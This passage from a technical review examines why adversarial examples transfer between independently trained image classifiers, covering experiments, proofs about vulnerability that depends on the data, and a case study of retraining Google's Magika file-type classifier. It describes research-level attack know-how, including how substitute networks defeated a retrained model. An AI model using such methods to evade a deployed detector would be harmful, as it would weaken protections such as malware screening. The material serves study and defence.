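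Pretraining raises a similar difficulty. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on ImageNet, the arrangement of the CIFAR-10 classes varied randomly between runs. They think training doesn't favor any particular arrangement when a network almost never confuses two classes. This alone would suggest less transfer between pretrained networks, but Bortsova and colleagues found more on two of their three medical tasks. However, pretrained networks can share features in all their earlier layers, so attacks may transfer even when the arrangement in the last layer differs.

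Gorton and Lewis also used toy networks but intervened on superposition more directly. Their networks had to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units. Such a network can store more features when each is rarely present, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features occurred. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped at a stage where pairs of features shared a dimension and pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features stored per dimension. In one comparison, an ordinary network had about twice as much interference as its adversarially trained counterpart.

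There is no comparable way to control superposition in real image networks, so Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activations into a small number of separate features. On ImageNet ResNet-18s, these autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition. PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last stage of the network as clean images did, while FGSM examples activated only 1.02 times as many.

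Both measurements are indirect, and another way of counting features gives a different result. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates how many neurons a network would need to store its features without interference. By that measure, adversarial training can increase the number of features even as it makes the network more robust.

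## Could the architecture and training recipe explain the shared weakness?

Architecture and training recipe explain part of the shared weakness, but they probably can't produce it without the training data. Before training, two networks with the same architecture have almost unrelated adversarial directions (the directions in which an attack moves an image). After one training step on different images, these directions can already be much closer, although neither network can classify anything yet. Architecture also influences which patterns a network learns, so two networks with the same architecture tend to share weaknesses that a network with a different one may lack.

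Networks with the same architecture usually also share an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), a loss function, image preprocessing and a set of labels. Training them on disjoint images changes none of these. Transfer between a disjoint-data pair therefore shows that the weakness doesn't depend on particular training images, but not that the data distribution alone is responsible. Several controls could help to separate the causes:

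- Change only the architecture, or only one part of the recipe. If attacks still transfer, the shared weakness does not depend on that part.
- Compare untrained networks. Any similarity must come from the architecture and the way the starting weights are drawn.
- Train on random labels. The images keep their natural structure, but nothing in them predicts the label of a new image.
- Train on noise, which removes the natural structure as well.

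### Changing the architecture

He, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, tried to split a perturbation into parts due to the seed, the architecture and the data. They used four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and an iterative attack with a budget of about 4/255. For each architecture, they took three steps:

1. They attacked four copies together, so that the weaknesses of single copies mostly cancelled out.
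2. Starting from that perturbation, they attacked twelve networks with the other three architectures and called the result the data part.
3. They removed from the first perturbation its component along the data part and called the remainder the architecture part.

The table shows how often each perturbation changed the label that new networks gave, averaged over the four architectures.

| Perturbation | New copies of the same architecture | Copies of the other three architectures |
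|---|---|---|
| From four copies of one architecture | 60% | 47% |
| Data part | 57% | 60% |
| Architecture part | 41% | 28% |

The architecture part worked better on its own architecture, while the data part worked about equally well on all four. This doesn't prove that the data part comes from the data alone, because all four architectures are convolutional and the part may include weaknesses that convolutional networks have in common. He and colleagues also isolated a seed-specific part, which fooled its source on 60% of images and new copies on only 20%, much like Nakkiran's non-transferring examples.

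Hwang and colleagues estimated which design choices matter most for transfer. They described their 69 ImageNet networks by 13 architectural components and fitted a model that predicted similarity between networks from differences in those components. The basic type of network (such as convolutional, transformer or MLP-Mixer) mattered most. The design of the first layer mattered about as much as the normalisation or activation function. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' finding that changing only the activation function hardly affected transfer.

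The drop in transfer between architectures does not measure how much of the weakness comes from the architecture, because some architectures can learn brittle patterns in the data that others cannot, as Engstrom and colleagues noted.

### Changing the optimiser

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, varied the optimiser while keeping the architecture and data the same. They trained ten networks with SGD and ten with Adam, varying the seed within each group, and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The table gives the transfer rates.

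| Architecture and data | SGD to SGD | Adam to Adam | SGD to Adam | Adam to SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 98% | 92% | 95% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 59% | 52% | 78% | 64% |
| VGG-11 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 83% | 49% | 62% | 50% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 88% | 93% | 86% | 89% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 66% | 58% | 65% | 44% |
| VGG-11 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 72% | 64% | 66% | 60% |

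The choice of optimiser changed the transfer rates, but sharing an optimiser gave little advantage on average. Across the six rows, the mean rate was 73% for pairs with the same optimiser and 71% for pairs with different ones. Ravikumar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the choice of optimiser is critical. Some of the rates are also based on a selected subset of images, since PGD fooled the Adam-trained VGG-11s on only about 3,300 of the roughly 8,300 CIFAR-10 images it could have targeted.

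With Carlini and Wagner's attack, set to produce confident mistakes, adversarial examples made on SGD-trained ResNet-18s fooled 88% of Adam-trained ones on CIFAR-10, compared with 15% in the other direction. Perturbation size may explain most of this difference. The attack doesn't fix the size in advance, and the perturbations computed on Adam-trained networks were about a quarter as long as those computed on SGD-trained ones.

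Larger changes to the recipe matter much more, as the weak transfer from ordinary to PGD-trained copies showed. Wang and colleagues found that transfer can be weak within one architecture when only one of the networks is robust, and stronger between robust networks with different architectures. Hwang and colleagues found a large drop between ResNet-50s with different training regimes, but two of their 22 networks were also trained on very large sets of extra images, so the recipe was not the only difference.

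### Alignment after one training step

*Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) measured how two networks' adversarial directions change in the first few steps of training. The main experiment trained two deep fully connected networks with independent starting weights to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128 images. The two networks' early batches had no images in common. After each step, BenShmuel averaged the angle between the two networks' adversarial directions over 100 test images.

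At the start, the angle was close to 90°, as expected for random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. After one step, it was below 40°, though both networks still had 50% accuracy and began to improve only at steps 3 and 10. The angle also fell between convolutional networks, between fully connected networks of different depths, and between two VGG-11s learning to tell goldfish from white sharks in ImageNet.

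If the two directions were 40° apart, a small transferred perturbation would keep about 77% of its effect, because the cosine of 40° is about 0.77. But BenShmuel replaced every angle *a* above 90° with 180° − *a*, because some correlations were negative. An average of 40° can so include pairs at 140°, for which an attack on one network would lower the other's loss. The experiment did not measure transfer rates.

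BenShmuel's explanation is that similar training updates give two networks similar first-layer weights, which in turn give them similar adversarial directions. Each first-layer neuron has one weight per input value, so its weight vector and each update to it have as many entries as the image. In a test with plain SGD and batches of 30 images, the average angle between the updates of two networks was 74–76°, compared with about 89° for random vectors. Updates within a single network were about as close to each other as updates from different networks. When the learning rate was large enough for the update to outweigh the starting weights, the average angle between the adversarial direction and the first-layer weight vectors was 66–73°.

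Adam strengthens the effect because its first step is larger. For a weight with gradient g and a learning rate η, the first changes are

SGD: −η · g

Adam: approximately −η · g/|g|, which is −η or +η

Gradients are usually much smaller than 1, so Adam moves each weight much further than SGD does at the same learning rate. With η = 0.01, Adam's first update to a neuron with 3,072 inputs has a length of about 0.55. A common default draws each starting weight uniformly from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, which gives a weight vector of length about 0.58. One Adam step can therefore be nearly as large as the neuron's entire starting weight vector. With SGD, BenShmuel needed a higher learning rate to see a clear effect.

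### Could the average image cause the alignment?

A short calculation shows how two networks can become aligned without learning to classify. Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output f(x), whose sign gives the class. Let eᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for training image xᵢ. If the step does not change which neurons are active, one SGD step on the first layer changes the input gradient by

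change in ∇ₓf(x) = −η · sum over i of eᵢ · k(x, xᵢ) · xᵢ

Here k(x, xᵢ) is the sum of the squared output weights of all neurons that are active for both x and xᵢ. It is never negative, and in a wide network it depends little on the seed. The change is therefore a weighted sum of the training images themselves. Now write each image as the average image m plus a remainder rᵢ, and shorten k(x, xᵢ) to kᵢ:

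change = −η · [m · (sum of eᵢkᵢ) + sum of eᵢkᵢrᵢ]

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average image is large, and both networks can move along it even if their batches have no images in common. The errors eᵢ have opposite signs for cats and dogs, so the first sum would nearly vanish if the batch were perfectly balanced and the network had no initial preference for either class. But real batches are rarely balanced, and an untrained network often favours one class. The dominant class depends partly on chance, so one network may move towards the average image and the other away from it. This could explain the negative correlations BenShmuel observed.

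Many recipes subtract the average image before training, which removes the first term, but BenShmuel does not state whether these experiments did. Even without the average image, the updates can align because photographs vary mostly along a few broad patterns of light and dark. An angle of 74° is about what one would expect between random vectors in a space of about ten dimensions.

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) prove that if the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, even training on random labels makes the first-layer weights vary along the same principal axes as the inputs (the directions in which the inputs vary independently). In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the filters' axes stayed close to those of image patches with both random and real labels. Two networks can therefore come to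 share these axes through the images alone. But the weights in the theorem average to zero, so a given weight vector can point either way along an axis.

BenShmuel also suggests that early alignment might occur on data that no network could learn, such as random noise, but reports no experiment. This is plausible because noise images share a grey average. Two independent noise images with pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, or an angle of 41°, but are nearly perpendicular once the average is subtracted. An experiment with noise would therefore have to report its preprocessing, since an alignment that disappears when the average is subtracted would be weak evidence about natural images.

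### Does the early alignment last?

BenShmuel offers some evidence that early alignment affects fully trained networks. Pairs of convolutional networks were trained with Adam to tell airplanes from cars, at a learning rate of either 0.01 or 0.0001. The higher rate caused strong early alignment, while the lower rate caused little. At the end of training, accuracy was about the same at both rates, but the angle between the paired networks' adversarial directions differed greatly. A second test with cats and dogs gave a similar result.

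BenShmuel proposes that correlated early updates bring the two networks near the same solution. But the learning rate affected every step, not just the first few, and it can change which patterns a network learns later. A cleaner test would use the high rate only for the first few steps, then train all the networks the same way. If the angles still differed at the end, the early steps would be the likely cause.

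### Directions an architecture favours before training

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, found that architectures have preferences among input directions before they see any data. They built artificial tasks in which a single direction v separates two classes:

x = ε · y · v + noise perpendicular to v

The label y is +1 or −1, and ε here is the strength of the class signal. A linear classifier can solve the task for any direction v. The researchers trained several convolutional networks on 10,000 images and varied v over patterns of different spatial frequency, from broad to fine. Nearly all the networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, but for many directions they classified new images poorly, and less accurately than logistic regression did. Removing the pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values, made performance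 much more even across frequencies.

To find an architecture's preferred directions without training it, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues drew many sets of random starting weights θ and computed

C = average over θ of ∇ₓf(x) · ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ

The neural anisotropy directions (NADs) are the eigenvectors of C, ordered from largest to smallest eigenvalue. Input gradients of untrained networks tend to be large along the first NADs and small along the last. When the researchers used each NAD as the class direction v, test accuracy fell steadily from the first NAD to the last.

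These preferences also affected learning on CIFAR-10. In one experiment, the team gave every training image a faint artificial mark that revealed its class, then tested a ResNet-18 on unmarked images. Accuracy was very low when the marks lay along the first NADs, because the network relied on them and ignored most other patterns, but almost normal when they lay along the last NADs. In another experiment, the team reversed the order of the NADs in every image, so that content along the first direction swapped places with content along the last, and so on. The networks still fitted the training data, but their test accuracy fell considerably, even though this rotation loses no information.

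Two later papers develop the idea. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) derives NADs from a linear approximation of the network at its starting weights. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) uses NADs to build datasets that a network can solve in more than one way, then tests which solution the network learns. Both papers, like the original work, study learning rather than transfer, so the link to transfer is still an inference.

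*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) attributes fine detail in adversarial perturbations to local convolutions, which apply the same small filter across the whole image. A filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies, so small filters let in fine detail. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations computed on networks with local convolutions contained more fine detail than those computed on fully connected networks. Perturbations for vision transformers contained less fine detail than those for a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy.

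Ortega Caro and colleagues also hid a class signal in the images, either in their broad patterns or in their fine detail. All the networks could use the broad signal. With the fine signal, a network with three layers of local convolutions reached 98% accuracy, compared with 41% for a fully connected network. Networks without local convolutions were vulnerable to a different kind of perturbation, but were not less vulnerable overall. On MNIST, which has little useful fine detail, local convolutions did not change the kind of perturbation that worked. The weakness to changes in fine detail therefore needed both an architecture that favours such detail and data that contain it.

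### Why the labels still matter

An attack transfers only if it pushes the target network in the harmful direction, so a preferred axis is not enough. Under common random initializations, an untrained network is as likely to compute −f as f. The gradients of two untrained networks may therefore lie along the same axes, but the cosine between them averages zero, and an attack on one network is as likely to lower the other's loss as to raise it. The same holds for two-class networks trained on independent sets of random labels, because swapping the two labels reverses the gradient. Networks trained on real labels do not have this symmetry, because a pattern that indicates cats in one training sample usually indicates cats in another.

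This suggests that architecture and recipe alone cannot explain consistent transfer at small budgets. The relabelling experiment also suggests that the data plays a role. The argument is weaker at large budgets and with many classes, where a move in either direction along a sensitive axis may change the label.

A direct test would train pairs of networks on disjoint images, some pairs with real labels and some with independent random labels, and compare transfer at the same perturbation budget. It should keep the sign of the cosine and include random noise of equal size as a baseline. The baseline matters because random labels also make networks more fragile, so two such networks could fail on the same perturbed image because almost any disturbance changes their answers. *Multi-attacks* (2023) compared ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 with real and with randomly shuffled labels, and searched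 for a single perturbation that would make the network assign each of 128 images its own chosen label. Such perturbations were easier to find for the networks trained on shuffled labels.

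## What can be proved about weaknesses that depend only on the data?

For some simplified kinds of data, a single perturbation computed from the data alone provably fools every two-layer network that gradient training can reach. Robust networks exist for the same data, so the weakness comes from the data and the training method together.

Results of this kind can support three different claims:

1. *Every accurate classifier is vulnerable.* For every accurate f and most images x, some small perturbation δ gives f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).
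2. *Every classifier that training finds is vulnerable.* The same holds for every f that a given training method can produce, but other accurate classifiers may be robust.
3. *The same perturbation fools them all.* Some small δ, chosen without looking at f, works for every f in the group.

Only the claim about a single perturbation directly implies transfer. Even if every classifier were vulnerable, each could have a different weak point, in which case an attacker would learn nothing about the others by attacking one.

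### Moving images towards the other class

The simplest perturbation that depends only on the data moves each image towards the average of the other class. Tramèr and colleagues proved a condition under which this works. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average images of two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let h be half the difference between them:

h = ½(μ₊ − μ₋) and δ = −ε · y · h/|h|

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b and two equally common classes, the average of y·f(x) is exactly w·h. A perturbation of length |h| lowers y·f(x) by w·h for every image, so the average falls to zero and some images must reach or cross the decision boundary. The argument requires w·h to be positive, as it is for any linear classifier whose average score is on the right side.

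A network also applies a weighted sum in its last layer, but to activations φ(x) instead of pixels, so f(x) = w·φ(x) + b. Let h_φ be half the difference between the classes' average activations, and let Δ be the cosine between w and h_φ. The perturbation changes the activations by

φ(x + δ) − φ(x) = α·h_φ + β·h⊥

where h⊥ is perpendicular to h_φ and equally long. The theorem states that the classifier gets some perturbed images wrong if Δ is much larger than its error rate and

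average of −yα ≥ 1 + (1 − Δ)/Δ · average of |β|

In other words, moving the image has to move the activations far enough towards the other class without moving them too far sideways. But the published factor (1 − Δ)/Δ is too small. The cosine between w and a sideways direction can be as large as √(1 − Δ²), so a valid proof needs the factor √(1 − Δ²)/Δ. At Δ = 0.51, this is 1.69 instead of 0.96. The correction doesn't affect linear classifiers, because their β is zero.

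Tramèr and colleagues tested the perturbation, with a Euclidean length of 4, on the 3s and 7s of MNIST. The digits stayed easy to read, although some showed a faint trace of the other digit.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Δ | Meets the published condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
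| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The theorem guarantees only that some images fail, and the measured damage was much greater. It was smallest for the convolutional network, the kind of model most relevant to photographs. A similar perturbation of Android apps, which changed fewer than 10 of 1,000 binary features on average, lowered accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear malware detector and to 72% for a neural network.

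Two accurate linear classifiers therefore share this weakness whatever samples they learned from, which agrees with the earlier calculation for classifiers with estimation errors. The guarantee is weaker for networks because their activations φ come from training, so one has to check the condition for each trained copy and cannot establish it from the data alone.

### Two accurate models whose attacks do not transfer

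Tramèr and colleagues also built a dataset on which adversarial examples don't transfer between two models, even though both models are accurate and each is vulnerable to attacks made against it. They began with two classifiers that tell 3s from 7s, a linear one and a quadratic one, which can use products of pixels as well as single pixels. On ordinary digits, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two.

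They then changed two pixels at the centre of every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The product of the two pixels therefore identifies the class perfectly, but a weighted sum of them does not. The linear classifier relied on the shape of the digit, while the quadratic one relied on the two pixels. An ordinary gradient attack fooled only the linear classifier, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled only the quadratic one.

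This example shows that adversarial examples need not transfer between two accurate models, even when both are vulnerable. The two models still have some adversarial examples in common, because applying both changes at once fools both. They also have different architectures. Two quadratic classifiers trained on these images would probably both rely on the mark, in which case attacks would transfer between them. The example is an extreme case of a useful but brittle pattern that only some architectures can learn.

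### A limit on every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a limit on robustness that applies to every classifier, however someone obtained it. They assume that a generator g produces each image from a list z of d independent random numbers with a standard normal distribution. The generator must be smooth, so that a small change to z causes only a small change to the image. In the simplest case,

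|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ L · |z − z′|

for some constant L. If no class makes up more than half of the images, then

P[some δ with |δ| ≤ η changes the label of x] ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

At η = 2L, the right side is 83%. Whether 2L is small depends on the length of an image. If L = 1 and images are typically as long as z, about √d, the perturbation is 20% of an image's length with 100 random numbers and 2% with 10,000.

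The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a property of high-dimensional normal distributions. If a region contains half of the probability, at least 97.7% of the total probability lies within a distance of 2 from that region. Any classifier with two equally common classes divides the values of z into two such regions, so the points in each region that are more than 2 from the other hold at most 2.3% of the total probability. At least 95% of images are therefore within 2L of an image with the other label. The inequality holds for regions of any shape, and a flat boundary between them is the most robust choice.

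Fawzi and colleagues extend the argument to two classifiers. If these disagree on a fraction q of the generated images, and no class is too common, then

P[some δ with |δ| ≤ η changes both labels] ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2) − 2q

The proof starts with the images that neither classifier assigns to a given class. It shows that most images of the class lie close to one of these, then subtracts the images on which the classifiers disagree. Summers and Dinneen's networks disagreed on 10.7% of CIFAR-10 test images. If two networks disagreed on the same share of generated images, the bound at η = 2L would be 83% − 21%, or about 62%.

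The theorem takes the claim that every accurate classifier is vulnerable and applies it to two classifiers at once. The perturbation may depend on the image and on both classifiers, so an attacker might need access to both to find it. The theorem therefore does not show that an attack computed on one classifier works on the other. The two classifiers may also give the perturbed image different wrong labels.

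The theorem holds for any way of dividing images into classes, including the correct one, so a perturbed image may really belong to the class that the classifier now gives it. The theorem also applies to human viewers. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people resist small perturbations, real photographs cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

They compared the limit with real networks, using images from a generator with 100 random inputs. The table gives the perturbation size needed to fool each classifier on a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the image's length. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

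| Classifier | Upper limit for any classifier | Measured, if the result must be an image the generator can produce | Measured, any perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 36% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| Wide ResNet with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network failed at perturbations 500 times smaller than the limit. Part of this gap may be due to a loose limit. But adversarial training on the same data made the perturbation needed to fool the network ten times larger, so most of the ordinary network's weakness was not inevitable and has to be explained by how it was trained.

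### What gradient training chooses

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and two classes:

N(x) = sum over j of vⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

The sign of N(x) gives the class. The training set contains m inputs x₁, …, xₘ, each of length √d, where d is the number of values in each input. The theorem requires the inputs to be nearly perpendicular to each other, with m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute value of xᵢ·xⱼ for any two different inputs. Each class must also make up at least a fixed fraction c of the set.

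The analysis uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work by other researchers had shown where it leads with common loss functions. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its weights θ keep growing, but their direction approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

minimise ½|θ|² while keeping yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

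Training thus favours networks that reach a score of 1 on every example with small weights. Vardi and colleagues proved that every network satisfying these conditions is vulnerable to the same vector:

z = η · (sum over i of yᵢxᵢ), with |z| at most a constant times √(d/(c²m))

For every training example, N(xᵢ − yᵢz) has the wrong sign. The direction of z and the factor η depend only on the training set. Yet a network with at least m hidden neurons can classify the same examples so robustly that changing any predicted label takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d.

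The proof starts from the first-order conditions, which force every wⱼ to be a weighted sum of training inputs. In neurons that raise the score, positive examples enter this sum with a plus sign and negative ones with a minus sign. In neurons that lower it, the signs are reversed. Subtracting z from a positive example therefore cannot make the first group raise the score more, but it makes the second group lower it more. All training examples have a score of exactly 1 or −1, so a change of 2 is enough to reverse the classification of any of them. Because z has a small component along each training input, many small effects add up to a large change in the score.

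This result proves that all trained networks are vulnerable and that they share an adversarial perturbation, and it covers any two networks that differ only in seed. The starting weights don't matter as long as training fits the data, and the two networks can have different widths. But the result applies to the training examples, not to new inputs, and two networks trained on different samples have different vectors z.

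In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues gave random labels to random inputs. With 1,000 input values, the vectors z of two independent samples would typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so there is no reason to expect networks trained on disjoint data to share the weakness. Copies trained on the same sample would share it fully, even though the labels follow no pattern. The experiments also went beyond the theorem's limit on sample size, to m = d^1.5. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still reversed the answers for all examples with nearly the minimum score, which made up at least 92% of the training set. The results changed little across widths from 100 to 8,000 neurons.

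Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs and so to disjoint-data pairs. Their data form k clusters, each with one label. An input is its cluster's centre μⱼ, of length √d, plus normal noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate. The clusters have to be few enough, and their centres close enough to perpendicular. With a training sample of at least k·(ln d)² examples, networks that satisfy the first-order conditions classify nearly all new inputs correctly, but with

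z = η · (sum over j of yⱼμⱼ), with |z| at most a constant times √(d/(c²k))

the perturbed input x − yz reverses their answer on nearly all new inputs. Here yⱼ is the label of cluster j, and c is a lower bound on each class's share of the clusters. The proof again shows that the network is sensitive to all k cluster directions at once.

This vector depends only on the centres, so two networks trained on disjoint samples are both vulnerable to it. If it fails on at most 1% of inputs for each network, it fools both on at least 98%. However, not every accurate classifier in this setting is vulnerable. Frei and colleagues also prove that a network with one neuron per cluster can resist perturbations up to √d/8, and when the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier is both accurate and robust.

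### From two clusters to many

An example shows where the weakness comes from. The inputs have d = 10,000 coordinates and no noise, and the centre of cluster j is 100 in coordinate j and 0 everywhere else. The example omits the constants bⱼ for simplicity.

With one positive and one negative cluster, the centres are (100, 0, 0, …) and (0, 100, 0, …), which are 141 apart. Training can reach the network

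N(x) = ReLU(x₁/100) − ReLU(x₂/100)

The classifier's score is 1 at the first centre and −1 at the second. Starting from the first centre, the perturbation computed from the centres lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by equal amounts. It reaches the boundary at (50, 50, 0, …), which is halfway between the clusters and a distance of 71 from each centre. No boundary could be further from both centres, so training creates no avoidable weakness when there are two clusters.

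Now take 100 clusters, 50 positive and 50 negative. At least two different networks satisfy the first-order conditions. One has a separate neuron for each cluster, and the other has a single neuron for each class:

per cluster: N(x) = sum₊ ReLU(xⱼ/100) − sum₋ ReLU(xⱼ/100)

per class: N(x) = ReLU(sum₊ xⱼ/100) − ReLU(sum₋ xⱼ/100)

Here sum₊ runs over the coordinates of the positive clusters and sum₋ over those of the negative ones. Starting from a positive centre, a perturbation of length 20 lowers all 50 positive coordinates by 2 and raises all 50 negative ones by 2. The per-cluster network's score falls from 1 to 0.98 − 50 × 0.02 = −0.02 and the per-class network's score falls from 1 to −1, so both networks misclassify the perturbed point.

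A robust alternative replaces each ReLU(xⱼ/100) in the per-cluster network with ReLU(xⱼ/50 − 1), so a coordinate has no effect until it exceeds 50. The same perturbation lowers this network's score only from 1 to 0.96, because the 50 small increases no longer have any effect. Training does not favour this network because it needs larger weights to reach the same scores.

| Clusters | Length that reaches the boundary, per-cluster network | Length that reaches the boundary, per-class network | Length the robust network withstands in any direction |
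|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 71 | 50 |
| 100 | 19.6 | 10 | 50 |
| 2,500 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 50 |

The two vulnerable networks also show that a shared weakness does not guarantee transfer. Suppose there are 100 clusters, and we lower the positive coordinates by 2 as before but raise only one negative coordinate, by 1. This perturbation has a length of about 14. It fools the per-class network, whose score falls to −0.01, but the per-cluster network's score is still 0.97. So an attack can exploit the way one network's neurons are arranged, even though a different perturbation would fool both networks. Nakkiran found something similar with CIFAR-10 networks.

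### The same inputs with other labels or another activation

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) identifies the kind of vulnerable network that ordinary gradient descent produces on similar clusters with exactly perpendicular centres. The analysis assumes that only the first layer is trained and that the weights start very small. After a finite number of steps, each neuron's weights are close to an average of its class's cluster centres, as in the per-class network above. The finite number of steps matters because the earlier theorems describe where training ends after unlimited time, and training can approach that end very slowly.

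Li, Pan and colleagues also proved that the weakness disappears if the same inputs are labeled by cluster instead of by class. The network then learns the clusters separately, and adding up its cluster scores gives a two-class classifier with nearly the best possible robustness. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that more detailed labels also improved robustness.

Changing the architecture can have a similar effect. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) replaces ReLU with a polynomial version on similar clustered data. Each neuron then tends to align with a single cluster, which makes the network accurate and robust. A perturbation computed only from the inputs can therefore fool every copy trained with one recipe but fail against copies trained with another.

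### When does a weakness in every model imply one attack on all?

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, ask this question for attackers and defenders with limited computing resources. Their attacker sends a batch of inputs of its own choice, rather than making small changes to given images. It succeeds if the defender answers many of them wrongly and cannot tell the batch from ordinary inputs.

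They prove that for every classification task that is easy enough to learn, either an attacker with resources of order S can defeat every defender with much less than √S, or a defender with resources of order S can publish a model that withstands every attacker with much less than √S, or both. The proof treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game. In such a game, if every randomised defence loses to some attack, then a single randomised attack does well against every defence.

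The theorem does not determine which alternative holds for photographs. If the universal attack exists, it fools any two copies within the resource limit, whatever their seeds or data. Gluch and colleagues construct a task that has such an attack, assuming that secure public-key encryption exists. The theorem does not extend to all generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers. Under stronger cryptographic assumptions, the same researchers construct a generative task that has neither the universal attack nor the defence when the gap in resources is slightly less than quadratic.

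### How far are the assumptions from real images?

Frei and colleagues' conditions on clusters are extremely strict at the size of real images. For ten clusters with exactly perpendicular centres in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the noise can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.017, when a typical coordinate of a centre has a size of 1. Every image would have to be almost identical to its cluster's centre. If the standard deviation were 1, even two clusters would need about 1.4 million dimensions. These limits come from the method of proof, and Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters.

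Their assumption also implies that a linear classifier gets nearly every input right, which is not true of ordinary photographs. The networks have only two layers, and training has to continue far past the point where it normally stops. Vardi and colleagues kept raising the learning rate in their experiments until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, to approach the theoretical end point.

The theorems also predict that, in the clustered setting, one vector fools every copy on nearly every input, with only its sign depending on the class. Image networks do not generally show this. Katzir and Elovici found that transfer success on CIFAR-10 varied greatly from image to image and changed with the seed of the source network.

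## Does retraining with a new seed protect a model, and can shared failures reveal a copy?

Retraining with a new seed gives a model only weak protection. On Google's file-type classifier, it reduced an attack's success rate from about 90% to 35%, but attackers who trained several networks of their own recovered most of that loss. Shared failures alone cannot reveal a copy, because independently trained networks share them too. In one small test, copies were identified using examples chosen to fool copies but not independent networks, although some ways of training a copy defeat this method.

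### Retraining a file-type classifier

A company that publishes a network can keep a retrained version for its own use, so that attackers can study the public weights but not the ones the company uses. Nasr and colleagues tested this defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* on Magika, an open-source network that recognises file types. Gmail uses Magika to help decide which specialised scanner should examine an attachment, and at the time of the study Gmail ran it with the public weights.

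The test set had 1,130 files, ten for each of 113 file types. With ten bytes changed, about 90% of attacks succeeded on the network they were computed on, and 35% succeeded on a network retrained with different starting weights and a different order of training examples. Magika misclassifies about 1% of unaltered files, and after subtracting that from both rates, the second is about 38% of the first. The study describes the attacker's and defender's training data as similar but not identical, so some of the drop may come from the data rather than the seed.

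Attackers succeeded much more often when they trained more substitute networks with different seeds. Adding even one network clearly raised the success rate, and with many it approached that of a direct attack. Nasr and colleagues conclude that attackers without extensive computing resources could still get past a retrained model.

Several stronger defences had similar limits. Changing the architecture or the choice of bytes that the network reads reduced transfer further, but attackers with enough varied substitutes could overcome both. The team also trained the public network so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private network's, but this helped only while the attacker relied on the public network alone. Adversarial training improved resistance to small changes but lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed ten bytes,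 and to below 90% when they changed 15.

Gmail now uses a version that scrambles the input with a secret key before it reaches the network. An attacker with 512 substitute networks, each trained with a different key, had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. This defence changes the input the network is trained on, so the private network differs from the substitutes in more than its seed. Nasr and colleagues warn that scrambling could reduce accuracy more on tasks with subtler patterns, and that an attacker who obtained the key and the weights could still succeed.

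### Why averaging over seeds helps the attacker

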